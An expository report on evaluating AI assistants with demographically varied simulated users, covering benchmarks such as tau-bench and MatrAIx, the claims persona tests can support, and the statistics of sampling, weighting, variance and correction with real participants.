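# Demographic diversity in simulated users: what it shows about whether an AI assistant generalises

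## Simulated users, personas and the claims they are used to support

A simulated user is a language model that plays the person talking to an AI assistant. Developers use simulated users to test assistants that give advice, teach, or carry out tasks such as rebooking a flight. A fixed list of questions is a poor test of these assistants because what a person types next depends on the assistant's last reply. Early tests mostly simulated cooperative, articulate users. Since 2025, a growing number of test designers have written profiles of people with different ages, occupations, cultures and home lives for the model to play.

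An assistant that does well with fifty simulated users seems likely to do well with people in general, but whether it will depends on how the designers chose the users' profiles, whether the model acts them out, and whether real people who fit those profiles would have behaved the same way.

In this report, the *assistant* is the AI system under test, whether it only converses or also uses software tools. A *persona* is the written profile that a simulated user works from, covering age, occupation, culture, habits and preferences. A *scenario* is the task that the simulated user brings, with its facts and circumstances, such as a parcel that has not arrived and its order number. The *target population* is the group of real people the developer wants to draw a conclusion about, such as all the customers of one airline.

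### A τ-bench conversation from start to finish

The usual example is τ-bench (tau-bench), a customer-service benchmark launched in June 2024 by Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents. It has 115 retail tasks, such as returning a delivered order, and 50 airline tasks, such as changing a reservation (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, *Lost in Simulation*, 2026).

Each task begins as a set of instructions for the simulated user. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), a successor from the same company, includes the instructions for one retail customer, Ivan Hernandez of San Diego. Hernandez wants to know when an order will arrive. If it has not shipped, he wants to cancel the air purifier in it. If the shop will not cancel just that item, he wants to cancel the whole order and take the refund on a gift card. If a gift card is impossible, he would rather keep the order.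 The instructions also list what he does not know, including the shipping status and his own e-mail address, and require him to be polite, brief and firm.

This text goes to one language model, together with general rules of conduct. Under these rules, the model should write one message at a time, use its own words, hold details back until the assistant asks for them, and never invent a fact that the instructions leave out. The assistant gets the shop's policy, 13 tools for reading and changing the shop's records, and whatever the simulated user types. It never receives Hernandez's instructions, so it learns about his successive fallback wishes only if they come up in the conversation.

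The assistant and the simulated user then take turns. On each of its turns, the assistant either writes to the customer or calls a tool. The policy requires it to identify him first, by e-mail address or by name and ZIP code. He has forgotten his e-mail address, so an assistant that insists on it cannot proceed. Once the simulated user's goal is met, it writes a marker that ends the conversation. Other markers signal a transfer to another agent or a conversation that has gone beyond what the scenario specifies.

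A program marks the assistant by comparing the shop's database at the end with the single final state that the designers recorded as correct. Seshadri and colleagues explain that it also searches the assistant's messages for any information the task required it to pass on. The assistant passes only if both checks succeed, with no partial credit. In Hernandez's case, the retail policy gives the assistant no way to drop one item from a pending order, and refunds go to the original payment method. If he paid by credit card, the correct final state is probably an unchanged database. An assistant that cancelled the order would then fail, even if the customer sounded satisfied.

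Later versions of τ-bench constrain the simulated user more tightly and put it in harder conditions. Barres and colleagues added a telecom domain in which the simulated user has its own tools, connected to a mock phone. When the assistant asks whether airplane mode is on, the answer comes from the phone's recorded state, which leaves the simulated user less room to improvise. The current version, *τ³-Bench*, which Sierra released on 18 March 2026, has a banking domain, where success still means making the right changes to the database, and a voice test whose simulated callers have accents, bad connections and adjustable settings for patience and interruption. Because τ-bench runs the simulator, assistant and automatic scoring in one loop, it has also become convenient for replacing simulated users with real people, as Seshadri and colleagues and *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for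 Agentic Tasks* (2026) both do.

Designers cannot use a database to check whether a patient understood an explanation. For such outcomes they use a judge, usually another language model, which assesses the transcript against written criteria. *PersonaChatBench* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses several such roles across 806 tasks in health, coding, mathematics, finance, customer service and travel, and separates the information each role receives.

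| Role in PersonaChatBench | What it receives | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant | Public task description, dialogue, permitted tools and policies | Replies, tool calls or a finished piece of work |
| Simulated user | Dialogue, the facts this user may know, the persona | The next message, or a decision to stop |
| Task evaluator | The finished work or conversation, with tests or reference answers | A task score |
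| Needs judge | Dialogue and a list of the persona's needs, fixed in advance | A verdict on each need, with evidence |
| Simulator auditor | Dialogue, the authorised facts, the persona | Findings on whether the simulated user kept to its part |

The needs judge scores a need only if the simulated user voiced it and the assistant then had a chance to respond, so a need that appears only on the persona card doesn't affect the score. Each scored need gets 1, 0.5 or 0, and the conversation's score is the average multiplied by 100.

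Other designs also give the profile to the assistant. Deng and colleagues contrast their own benchmark with LaMP, a test of personalised writing in which the model under test works from a user's profile. *PersonaFactory* (Doan, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) also shows the profile to the answering model, but does so to produce training conversations, which it stores without the profile. An assistant that has the profile only needs to use it, while one that doesn't must work out from the conversation what sort of help the person wants, so a high score means something different in each case. Both situations occur in practice. A bank has records on its customers, while a chat assistant may have no information about a new user.

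### Why developers simulate users, and why they began to vary them

Money is the most obvious reason to use simulated users. In 2025, with GPT-4.1 playing both the user and the assistant, a τ²-bench conversation cost Barres and colleagues 14 to 15 cents, and running every task in all three domains once cost about 40 dollars. Testing with people also takes longer. Seshadri and colleagues allowed human participants 35 to 40 minutes for four retail tasks. Li, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *MatrAIx*, a testing platform with 8.3 billion persona records, say that recruiting and scheduling people takes weeks, while simulation takes hours of computation. They also stress that simulated tests can be repeated. After changing an assistant, a developer can run the same simulated users with the same requests and compare the two versions, which is hard to do with volunteers who remember the first round.

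Li and colleagues think that simulated users can reveal failures before release even if they imitate real users imperfectly, as long as they are varied enough. This seems right, since a developer who reads a transcript in which the assistant cancels the wrong booking has found a fault, whether the user was real or simulated. But it is much harder to determine how often that fault would affect real customers.

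The argument for varying simulated users is that people use the same product in different ways. Li and colleagues give the example of a novice programmer, who may want explanations, small edits and frequent confirmation, while an expert wants terse replies and an assistant that acts without checking in. An average score from one standard simulated user hides this difference. Seshadri and colleagues object that many evaluations treat users as a homogeneous group. Doan and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the text from which most simulated users derive. It produces what they call "one averaged user", who is monolingual, wordy and well punctuated, with none of the lower-case fragments, typing errors or switches between languages that real people produce.

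Barres and colleagues took the early, simple step of storing the persona separately from the scenario, so that a designer can pair any persona with any scenario. They wrote two personas for the telecom tasks. The "Easy" one is a 41-year-old office administrator with average technical skills who listens patiently and reports back on each instruction. The "Hard" one is a 64-year-old retired librarian who finds technology overwhelming, interrupts with anxious questions and worries that restarting the phone will lose her family photographs. Some tasks use a simulated user with no persona. The two personas differ in age, job, skill and temperament, so if an assistant performed better with one than the other, it would be unclear which of these differences was responsible.

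### What goes into a persona

Newer personas often look like completed forms. The MatrAIx schema has 1,290 fields, including age bracket, region, cultural background, household size, life stage, work schedule and sleep schedule, and each field has a fixed list of permitted values. Doan and colleagues divide their personas into a background layer (age, occupation, region, education and native language) and a style layer (capitalisation, punctuation, emoji, typing errors and a sample message). The short persona below is an invented example of this kind.

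| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Age bracket | 55–64 |
| Occupation | Hospital laundry worker, night shift |
| Region and languages | Luxembourg; Portuguese at home, French at work |
| Cultural background | Portuguese; moved abroad as a young adult |
| Household | Lives with her mother and a teenage grandson |
| Relationships | Widowed; her daughter usually deals with online accounts |
| Daily routine | Sleeps from 8 a.m. to 3 p.m.; uses her phone on the bus |
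| Writing style | Short lower-case messages, few commas |
| Preference | One instruction at a time |

Suppose this woman, rather than Hernandez, wants to cancel the air purifier. If the design keeps the persona private, the assistant sees only her short messages and whatever she happens to mention in them. Her writing style is apparent from the first line. Her sleeping hours would matter if the shop offered her a morning delivery slot, but otherwise they would probably not affect the conversation. The effect of many other persona fields also depends entirely on the scenario.

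Filling in a form field by field can also produce people who are hard to picture. *PersonaScienceBench* (2026), a test of AI research assistants, includes the full profile of a retired woman over 85 in rural Eastern Europe. Her ethnic background is White, her cultural background is "Collectivist (East Asian)", and her formative decade is the 1920s, which taken literally would make her about 100 or older. These details might not matter to a designer looking for faults, but they should matter to one estimating how well an assistant serves elderly people in Eastern Europe.

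### Four claims

A *stability claim* is a claim that an assistant performs about equally well across the personas tested. A typical example, invented here, is "Success rates differed by no more than three points across our twelve personas." This claim covers only those twelve personas, and it would be false if any one of them had a clearly lower success rate on the same tasks.

A stability claim can also be true but uninformative. If the model ignored the profiles and wrote the same courteous messages for all twelve, the scores would agree because there was in effect only one user. Designers therefore check *persona adherence*, which is whether a simulated user acts as its profile says. A simulated user can have this without *human fidelity*, which is whether it acts as real people of that description do. For example, a simulated customer with an impatient profile follows it by complaining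 about the delay in every message, even if it stays to the end, but real impatient customers may close the window after the second reply. Deng and colleagues state that their audits assess adherence and do not establish equivalence to human behaviour.

A paper has to address fidelity once it makes claims about real people, such as "the assistant would resolve about 70 per cent of our customers' requests". This is a *population claim*, which uses the average score to estimate performance among the target population. It is false if real customers behave differently enough from simulated ones to change the success rate. *Probe What-If Worlds Before You Ship* (2026) cites recent work that tries to spell out the assumptions needed to infer human outcomes from simulated responses.

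The claim can fail even when every conversation is lifelike, because it also requires *representativeness*, meaning that the personas closely match the target population in the shares and combinations of their attributes. If the assistant succeeds with 90 per cent of confident users and 50 per cent of hesitant ones, a set of personas split evenly between the two gives an average success rate of 70 per cent. If only one customer in five is hesitant, the true rate is 82 per cent. The mix matters here only because the assistant's success rate differs between the two groups. Sampling theory addresses how large and how well chosen a set must be.

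A *subgroup claim* uses the assistant's score with one kind of persona to estimate how well it serves real people of that kind. An example is "Customers over 65 completed 60 per cent of their requests, against 75 per cent for younger customers". This claim would be false if, for instance, real customers over 65 were quicker to correct the assistant than the simulated ones. The overall average can be accurate even when the subgroup estimates are wrong, because an estimate that is too low for older customers can cancel out one that is too high for younger customers. A single persona is also weak evidence about a group, because people who fit the same description can differ widely. Many retired librarians, for example, spent decades running computer catalogues.

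The strongest claim takes the form "consistent results across forty diverse personas suggest that the assistant will generalise to new users and new services". This *transfer claim* extends the result to kinds of users and scenarios that nobody tested. It can be false if the tests omit even one important case, such as people who share an account with a spouse, or a familiar persona who wants a refund because of a death in the family rather than a late parcel.

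Designers who claim that results will transfer usually cite *coverage*, meaning how much of the range of possible users a set of personas spans, regardless of how common each kind is. In *Persona Generators*, Paglieri, Cross and colleagues (2026) call this "support coverage" and distinguish it from "density matching", which means reproducing the proportions found in a population. They argue that stress tests need coverage because rare users with extreme behaviour often cause the critical failures, and a set matched to population shares will contain very few of them. A representative sample of 25 customers, for example, may well include nobody who is blind. A set with one persona of every kind may cover a great deal without representing any actual population, but its coverage depends on what counts as a kind. Paglieri and colleagues measure coverage along axes that they fix beforehand for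 each questionnaire, typically two or three, so a set can score very well and still lack users who are unusual in some other respect.

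## What a set of personas can prove statistically

A persona test produces results for the personas in it, and three of the four claims go beyond those results. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) argues that a claim needs stronger evidence the further it lies from what the tester measured. For example, a high score on Mathematical Olympiad problems is reasonable evidence that an AI system can solve textbook exercises in linear algebra, but weak evidence that it reasons like a human expert. The paper quotes the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl, who wrote in 1955 that "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." Fifty transcripts from simulated users may therefore be enough to support one conclusion about an assistant but far too few to support another.

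### What each claim requires

Salaudeen and colleagues take five kinds of validity from psychological testing and think that two of them, content and external validity, need checking for every claim. Content validity is the extent to which a test includes all the relevant cases. Here it depends on which personas and scenarios the test covers. External validity is the extent to which a result holds in other settings and with other people. Unrepresentative samples and unrealistic test conditions both threaten it, and a test with simulated users can easily have both problems.

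| Claim | How it treats the personas | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Stability | As the only users of interest | The same tasks for every persona, and enough conversations to put an upper limit on the largest gap |
| Population | As a sample of real users | A named population, its true shares, and simulated users who succeed about as often as real ones |
| Subgroup | As a sample of one kind of person | Several varied personas of that kind, and a check against real people of that kind |
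| Transfer | As a sample of kinds of user and scenario | Tests on kinds that the developer set aside, or a reason to think that untested kinds resemble tested ones |

Nobody can check a claim about a population until the developer says which population it concerns. *A shared standard for valid measurement of generative AI systems' capabilities* describes measurement as finding the amount of some concept in a population of instances. It distinguishes describing the instances at hand from inferring something about the wider population. "The assistant succeeded with 240 of our 300 simulated customers" is a description. To turn it into an inference, the developer has to say who the 300 stand for. *Whose Personae?* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) adds that the developer also has to say what task they are doing.

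### Weighting the groups

In a hypothetical test that adds occasional users to the earlier example, the assistant succeeds with 90 per cent of confident users, 80 per cent of occasional users and 50 per cent of hesitant users. If these groups make up 60, 30 and 10 per cent of the personas, the average success rate is 0.6 × 90 + 0.3 × 80 + 0.1 × 50 = 83 per cent. If they make up 20, 30 and 50 per cent, it is 67 per cent. A developer who tests with the first mix but has customers like the second would expect the assistant to fail in about one conversation in six, when it would actually fail in about one in three.

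Weighting can repair this if the developer knows the true shares and every group has at least some personas. Paglieri and colleagues argue that a designer whose personas cover the full range can later resample them to match any target population. They are right, but doing so makes the estimate less precise. If the invented test has 100 personas in the first mix and the developer wants the average for the second, each confident persona gets a weight of 1/3, each occasional one a weight of 1 and each hesitant one a weight of 5. A standard approximation for the effective number of personas is the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of the squared weights, which here is 10,000/287, or about 35. Ten hesitant personas now determine half the result, and if each has a single pass-or-fail conversation, two chance failures among them can lower the average by ten points.

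Weighting also assumes that the personas in a group resemble the group's real members in whatever affects success. *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2025), which reweights people's ratings of AI output, states a similar assumption, called "no concept drift", that people with the same recorded characteristics respond in the same way in the sample and in the target population. If only age is recorded, and the older people in the sample are mostly retired engineers, giving them more weight will not make them resemble older people in general.

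A set of personas can have the right share of each attribute and still give the wrong average success rate. The share of each attribute on its own is its *marginal distribution*, and the shares of the combinations are the *joint distribution*. In another invented case, half of all customers are over 60, half have poor eyesight, and the assistant succeeds with 50 per cent of people who are both and 90 per cent of everyone else. If the two attributes are unrelated, a quarter of customers are both, and the average is 80 per cent. If the customers over 60 are the same people as those with poor eyesight, half are both, and the average is 70 per cent, although the marginal distributions are the same.

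### Variance from personas, tasks, simulator models and repeated runs

A well-weighted average is still uncertain, because a different draw of personas or tasks would have given a different number. Generalizability theory splits this uncertainty by source. Each source is called a *facet*, and the analyst estimates how much variance each facet and each combination of facets contributes. Cronbach and three colleagues set out the theory in *The Dependability of Behavioral Measurements* (1972) for tests of people, where a pupil's mark depends partly on the examiner and the choice of questions. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) applies it to language models that rate requests written by learners of English.

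For a test with simulated users, the components might look like this.

| Component | Meaning | Number that divides it |
|---|---|---|
| Persona | The assistant serves some users worse on every task | Personas |
| Task | Some tasks are harder for everyone | Tasks |
| Simulator model | One model plays all its users as easier to serve than another does | Simulator models |
| Persona and task | A certain user has trouble with a certain task | Personas × tasks |
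| Persona and model | Two models play the same profile differently | Personas × models |
| Task and model | One model is especially poor at presenting a certain task | Tasks × models |
| All three together | The trouble appears only in one specific combination | Personas × tasks × models |
| Repeated run | An identical set-up ends differently the second time | All conversations |

The variance of the average score is the sum of these components, each divided by the number in the last column. This formula applies to a *crossed* design, which combines every persona with every task and every simulator model. A test with 500 personas and one simulator model can be less precise than it looks, because the model component is divided by one.

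Whether a source of variation counts as error depends on the claim. For a stability claim about twelve named personas, the differences between them are the finding, but for a population claim the same differences are sampling error, because twelve other people would have given a different average. In Kishore's worked example, which uses artificial data, treating the three rating models as the only ones of interest raises the reliability coefficient from 0.93 to 0.98, but the higher figure applies only to judgments by those three models.

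Repeating the same conversation reduces only the last component. In Kishore's artificial data, repeated ratings by one model with one prompt agreed almost perfectly, at 0.91 to 0.94, but the reliability coefficient was only 0.74 once other acceptable prompts and models counted as sources of error. Five runs of the same configuration raised it to 0.78, while four calls spread over two prompts and two models raised it to 0.88. By the same logic, a developer who can run 1,000 conversations and wants a reliable average should usually use them for new personas and tasks.

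Some repetition is still necessary to tell how large the run component is. In *EVA-Bench* (2026), a test of voice assistants, differences between repeated trials of one scenario contributed more variance than differences between scenarios on all nine measures. *VitaBench* (2025), a test of tool-using assistants, settled on four runs per task after resampling the results of 32 trials. Repeats can also mislead if answers are cached. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) found that 99.8 per cent of repeated requests at first returned an identical stored answer, because the service between the experimenter and the models was caching them. This made the models look perfectly consistent.

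Anand's main result is that the choice of judge model limits how reliable the scores can be. If one judge favours certain systems, that preference stays in the scores no matter how many questions the tester adds. In the study, nine judge models, including Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, scored the answers of 42 systems (14 models with three prompts each). On questions from MT-Bench, a well-known chat benchmark, the reliability of a single judge could never exceed 0.60, or 0.80 if the choice was limited to six current judges. The ceiling depends on the method, and it rose to 0.986 when the judges compared two answers side by side instead of giving each a mark. The same algebra applies if one simulator model plays every persona and its manner suits some assistants better than others, but Anand measured judges, so the size of the effect for simulators is an open question.

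#### Crossed and nested tasks

A designer can also give each persona its own tasks, which makes the design *nested*. In an invented example, 20 personas have ten tasks each, and task difficulty has a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. If every persona has the same ten tasks, difficulty cancels out when the designer compares two personas. If each has its own ten, the random choice of tasks gives the difference between two equally well-served personas a standard error of about 9 points.

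Nesting estimates the overall average more precisely because it samples 200 tasks instead of ten, which cuts the standard error due to task difficulty from 6.3 points to 1.4. Claims about stability call for a *matched-task comparison*, an experiment that keeps the task fixed and changes only the simulated user, while claims about a population benefit from a wide range of tasks. Real people also bring different tasks, so crossing every persona with every task creates unrealistic pairings, such as teenagers asking how to draw their pensions. Those pairings are fine for a comparison but don't represent a typical day's customers well.

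The worst design gives each persona a single task that no other persona gets. Suppose a night-shift laundry worker who writes short messages fails to get a disputed bill corrected. The cause may be her short messages or the difficulty of the dispute, and no analysis of the scores can separate the two.

### A thousand personas from one model

If a model plays one persona as too patient, it will probably play others as too patient as well. If the errors of any two personas have correlation ρ, a set of n personas carries as much information as n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. Suppose ρ is 0.05. Then 1,000 personas have an effective sample size of 1,000/50.95, or about 20, while 100 personas have one of about 17. Adding more personas can never raise the effective sample size above 1/ρ, which is 20 in this example.

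The formula assumes that errors vary around the right answer, so that another simulator model might err in the other direction. A bias that all simulators share therefore never averages out. Kishore built such a bias into artificial data by making all the rating models score longer texts higher. None of the usual checks for reliability and agreement with human raters revealed it, and part of it was counted as real differences in quality.

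Adding simulated users can make the conclusion worse, because the error bars shrink around the wrong value. In *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?*, Huang, Wu and Wang (2025) give the example of a test question that 40 per cent of real students and 60 per cent of simulated students answer correctly. The confidence interval is too wide to be useful with six or fewer simulated students, and with about 18 or more it is so narrow that it excludes the true value. They propose choosing the number of simulated answers by testing the simulator on similar questions that real people have already answered. This number indicates how many real respondents would provide as much information as the model.

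Bang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*, asked sixteen models to predict what share of a population would choose each answer to 961 survey questions. A model is worth 20 respondents if its average squared error equals that of 20 people picked at random. The weakest models were worth 6 respondents and the best, Claude Fable 5.2, was worth 23. All sixteen together were worth only 25, though they would have been worth 207 if their errors had been unrelated. When the best model missed by more than five points, the second best erred in the same direction 93 per cent of the time, so agreement between simulators is weak evidence that they are right.

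These models mostly estimated percentages directly instead of holding conversations, and a panel of sixteen simulated personas was not consistently better. The figures therefore don't give the effective sample size of an assistant test, but they suggest that using several simulator models will help less than the algebra for independent models implies. On a set of more recent poll questions, adding twelve other models to the strongest one was worth 1.5 more respondents, while showing the strongest model the real results of three other questions from the same survey was worth 7.

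### Counting combinations

Persona sets can miss most combinations of attributes, though many look comprehensive because they include every listed age, occupation and culture. For example, a hypothetical scheme with five age bands, ten occupations, ten cultures and four social patterns, such as living alone or caring for a parent, allows 5 × 10 × 10 × 4 = 2,000 combinations. A set of 50 personas can cover at most 2.5 per cent of them. It cannot even include every pairing of occupation and culture, since there are 100 such pairings and each persona supplies one. Adding a fifth attribute with three values would raise the total to 6,000 combinations and reduce the share covered to below 1 per cent.

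Covering only a small share of the combinations isn't always a problem. Some are so rare that a developer can reasonably ignore them, at least for a population claim. The effect of each attribute may also not depend on the others, so that being over 75 lowers the success rate by the same amount in every occupation and culture. The designer then needs to estimate only 26 numbers: a baseline and one adjustment for each attribute value not in the baseline (4 + 9 + 9 + 3). Fifty well-chosen personas could be enough to estimate them, given enough conversations with each. *A Three-Tier Persona Vector for Controllable User Simulation in Agentic Evaluation* (2026) describes personas built for factorial experiments of this kind, in which designers vary several attributes systematically.

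But this reasoning relies heavily on the assumption that attributes affect performance separately. If the assistant struggles only with older users who write in a second language, a set may include older users and second-language writers but nobody who is both, and the problem would not appear in its scores. Since a single persona is weak evidence about a group, claims about a combination of attributes also need several personas with that combination, which makes the required set even larger.

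### Gaps that arise by chance

When a developer compares several personas, part of the gap between the best and worst scores is luck. Suppose an assistant serves seven personas equally well, and the test measures each success rate with a standard error of 2 percentage points. The expected gap between the highest and lowest scores is 2.7 standard errors, or about 5.4 points, and one test in twenty would produce a gap above 8.3 points. The expected gap would be 2.3 points with two personas and 7.5 with twenty. These figures assume independent errors. In a crossed test, where every persona attempts the same tasks, the standard error should exclude variation in task difficulty.

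At a success rate of 80 per cent, a standard error of 2 points requires 400 independent conversations per persona. With 100 conversations each, the standard error is 4 points, and even if the assistant serves seven personas equally well, the expected gap between their highest and lowest measured success rates is almost 11 points.

A developer can measure the chance gap directly, rather than rely on theory, by testing the same thing twice. Anand generated two extra sets of answers from twelve of the systems without changing their configuration, then checked how often the analysis wrongly found a difference between the paired sets. In *AgentPersonaBench* (2026), which tests how well models act out personas, two identical runs of a model differed by 1.1 to 2.3 points on average and by as much as 4.7. A developer could do the same with simulated users by entering one persona under two names and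 comparing the gap between the two copies with the gaps between different personas.

A small test will often find no statistically significant difference between personas simply because its scores are noisy, so that result does not show that performance is stable. To claim that success rates differ by at most three points across twelve personas, the developer has to rule out larger gaps. At a success rate of 80 per cent, each persona would need roughly 1,900 conversations before the gap expected by chance between the highest and lowest scores fell to three points, and more before the claim was secure.

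### Refuting and supporting generalisation

A single failure with a real customer refutes the claim that the assistant succeeds with everyone, but successes support that claim much more slowly. Suppose a developer draws 100 customers at random and the assistant serves all of them well. If the true failure rate were 3 per cent, the probability of this result would be 0.97^100, or almost 5 per cent. By the usual 95 per cent standard, the test therefore can't rule out a failure rate near 3 per cent. For larger samples of n customers with no failures, the upper limit is about 3/n, so showing that the assistant fails fewer than one customer in a thousand would take about 3,000 customers without a failure.

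The limit is much looser for small groups. If ten of the 100 customers are over 75 and the assistant serves all ten well, the failure rate for customers over 75 could still be as high as 26 per cent. The same arithmetic applies to a transfer claim, because its sample consists of kinds of user. A developer might set aside ten kinds of user until the assistant is finished, and then run a thousand conversations with each. Even if the assistant did well with all ten, it could still fail with up to 26 per cent of kinds, and that limit holds only if the ten were drawn at random from a list of every kind that exists, which nobody has. Support for a transfer claim therefore has to come partly from evidence of why the assistant works, such as evidence that it asks for missing information whoever the user is.

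All these limits assume random draws from the target population. With 100 simulated users, the 3 per cent limit applies to the imaginary population that the persona writer and the simulator model produce together, rather than to the target population.

Simulation also makes it harder to refute a claim about an assistant. In a long conversation, a simulated customer may forget its part and start offering refunds to the assistant. If the assistant then does something foolish, a real person would be unlikely to cause the same failure. The transcript refutes the claim that the assistant copes with all simulated users, but to refute the same claim about real users, somebody has to judge whether a person might have sent those messages, and preferably have a person try to reproduce the failure. Even a real failure refutes only the claim that the assistant always succeeds. An assistant with a 70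 per cent success rate should fail about 30 customers in 100, so a single failure is no evidence against that figure.

### Correcting a simulated result with real people

A developer can use a small sample of real people to measure a simulation's error, then subtract that error from the result of a much larger simulation. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) developed this method in *Prediction-Powered Inference* for scientists who have many machine predictions and few measurements. The following example applies it to an assistant, using invented numbers.

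The developer takes the profiles of 10,000 randomly drawn customers, simulates each of them with a typical task, and finds a success rate of 0.70. Another 200 randomly drawn customers use the assistant themselves, and the developer also simulates these 200 with the same tasks. The real people succeed at a rate of 0.55 and the simulated versions at 0.68. The simulation therefore overestimates the success rate by 0.13, and the corrected estimate is 0.70 − 0.13 = 0.57.

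The developer could have reported 0.55. The extra 0.02 comes from the simulations, in which the 200 people did slightly worse than the 10,000. This suggests that the 200 were, by chance, slightly harder to serve than the average customer.

The method improves precision only if the simulation predicts individual outcomes well enough. The 95 per cent interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 times the square root of the sum of two terms. The first is the variance of the difference between simulated and real outcomes, divided by 200, and the second is the variance of the simulated outcomes, divided by 10,000. The 200 people alone would give 0.55 ± 0.07. If simulated and real outcomes match in 85 per cent of cases, the corrected interval is 0.57 ± 0.05, as precise as about 360 people without any simulation. If they match in only 65 per cent of cases, the margin is ± 0.08, which is less precise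 than using the 200 people alone. A later version, PPI++, reduces the influence of poor predictions, but its gain still depends on the correlation between predicted and real outcomes, as *Augmented Hypothesis Testing with Persona-Based LLM Simulations* (2026) explains.

The basic method works even if the simulation is inaccurate or biased, provided both samples are independent random draws from the same population. Most persona sets fail this condition because a designer or a language model made them up. The 200 people must also come from the target population. If they are volunteers who enjoy trying new software, the correction will fit people like them rather than the target population. Finally, the simulator must be set up without using the 200 results, because a developer who adjusts its instructions until it matches those people will underestimate its error with everyone else.

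Guerdan and colleagues tried to relax the sampling requirement. They studied ratings of AI output, where some people are more likely than others to take part or finish. Their *doubly robust* method combines two models. One predicts human ratings, partly from the ratings a language model gives when playing each person. The other reweights the human sample to resemble the target population. The estimate is valid if either model is good enough. In their simulations, when the human sample was skewed, the intervals from standard prediction-powered methods missed the true value far too often, while theirs remained reliable under larger skews. The method still assumes no concept drift, so it cannot correct for unrecorded differences between volunteers and customers.

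*This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) objects that by the time a researcher has enough people to estimate the simulation's bias reliably, those people may be enough to answer the question without the simulation. In the invented example, narrowing the interval from 7 points to 5 on either side may not change any decision. The correction also applies only to the average. If ten of the 200 people are over 75, the developer has only those ten to correct the estimate for that group. When the developer changes the assistant, the 0.13 may no longer hold, because real and simulated users may react differently to the new version.

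## Personas matched to population statistics

Researchers often don't say which population their personas represent. Batzner and colleagues reviewed 63 peer-reviewed papers from January 2023 to April 2025 that gave personas to language models. In 41 of them (65 per cent), the main text doesn't explicitly discuss whether the personas are representative. In 27 (43 per cent), the personas stand for an undifferentiated "general population". Five papers target an occupation and three a group of patients. Thirty papers, about half, mention no sociodemographic attribute in the main text. In the others, gender (25 papers) and age (19) are the most common attributes. Language and disability, which probably affect how someone uses an assistant more than gender does, appear in five papers each.

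The review covers every kind of persona experiment, including studies of bias that have no simulated user, and its search ended before most of the benchmarks below came out. Its figures are therefore evidence about the habits of the field, and only indirectly about tests of assistants. Batzner and colleagues turned their coding scheme into a checklist with six headings:

- Application: which task and ability does the experiment measure, and in what setting?
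- Population: whom do the personas stand for, and which attributes describe them?
- Data source: where do the personas come from, and how did the researchers build or change them?
- Ecological validity: do the personas follow the distribution of the relevant users, on what evidence, and does the interaction resemble real use?
- Reproducibility: can others obtain the code, the documentation and the complete set of personas?
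- Generalisability: did the researchers compare groups and earlier methods, and disclose their funding, backgrounds and limitations?

They recommend basing personas on census data or user statistics wherever possible. They also warn that accurate demographics do not make an interaction realistic, and ask researchers to assess the two separately. In 38 of the 63 papers, real users would be unlikely to create the setting, such as a prompt that begins by describing a politically liberal person who opposes military expansion. Several benchmarks from 2025 and 2026 at least partly follow the advice about statistics.

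### How MatrAIx builds a persona

The fullest attempt is MatrAIx, from August 2026. Li and colleagues draw each persona's 1,290 attributes in order, so that each draw can depend on earlier ones. A graph with 6,999 arrows records the dependencies, such as an arrow from age to education and arrows from primary language and region to English proficiency. Drawing each attribute separately from published statistics would give the right totals but absurd people, such as teenagers with doctorates. The graph also has 18 hidden factors, such as financial security, which make related attributes vary together but do not appear in the finished persona.

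The probability of a value v, given the attributes that point to it, is proportional to a product of three terms:

P(v | earlier attributes) ∝ π(v) × r(v) × m(v)

The prior, π(v), is the share of the whole population with value v. The adjustment, r(v), is the ratio of v's share within a group, such as people in North America, to its share overall. If several groupings apply, the method multiplies their ratios, and an exponent on each ratio controls how much it counts. The mask, m(v), is 0 if a rule forbids the combination and 1 otherwise. The method then rescales the results to add up to 1.

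Li and colleagues illustrate this with invented figures for the English proficiency of someone in North America whose primary language is English.

| Proficiency | Prior | Share among people whose primary language is English | Share in North America | Adjustment | Mask | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 2% | 10% | 0.022 | 0 | 0% |
| Basic | 30% | 8% | 20% | 0.178 | 1 | 2.8% |
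| Fluent | 25% | 30% | 35% | 1.68 | 1 | 22.4% |
| Native | 15% | 60% | 35% | 9.33 | 1 | 74.7% |

For "Native", the adjustment is 60/15 × 35/15, or 9.33. The mask is separate from the adjustment, so unusual people stay in the population. For example, an English speaker with only basic proficiency is rare but possible, whereas one with no English at all is a contradiction.

The multiplication treats language and region as independent evidence, but they overlap. In the example, the probability of "Native" is 60 per cent based on language alone and rises to 75 per cent when region is added, although much of what region indicates about someone's English is already clear from their first language. A smaller exponent would correct for this, but choosing the right one requires data on all three attributes together, and the method exists because such data are usually missing.

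The graph also reflects what statisticians have published. Li and colleagues add an arrow when a source breaks one attribute down by another, and they ask a language model to suggest missing pairs, which people accept or reject. The 1,290 attributes form 831,405 pairs, and fewer than one in a hundred has a direct arrow. The other pairs can still be related through shared causes, but the method treats them as independent if they have none. A missing arrow may therefore mean that two attributes are unrelated or that nobody has published a table relating them.

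Cleaning the data afterwards changes the shares slightly. The team started with about 10 billion records and used 21 rules against contradictions to remove 239,310 of them, or one in 42,000. Where synthetic records had identical values on 14 chosen attributes, they kept only one, which removed another 253 million, about 2.5 per cent. The most common combinations recur many times in a real population, so this step mainly removes records of ordinary people.

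### What the million-record release contains

The public version of MatrAIx has just under a million records, and most of them come from sources about real people.

| Source | Records | Whom it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 400,000 | People drawn from the graph |
| Wikipedia | 323,438 | People with a biography in the encyclopaedia |
| Stack Overflow survey | 113,120 | Users of a website for programmers |
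| Amazon reviews | 97,915 | Frequent reviewers |
| General Social Survey | 63,532 | Adults living in the United States |
| PRISM | 1,487 | Participants in a study of preferences about AI |
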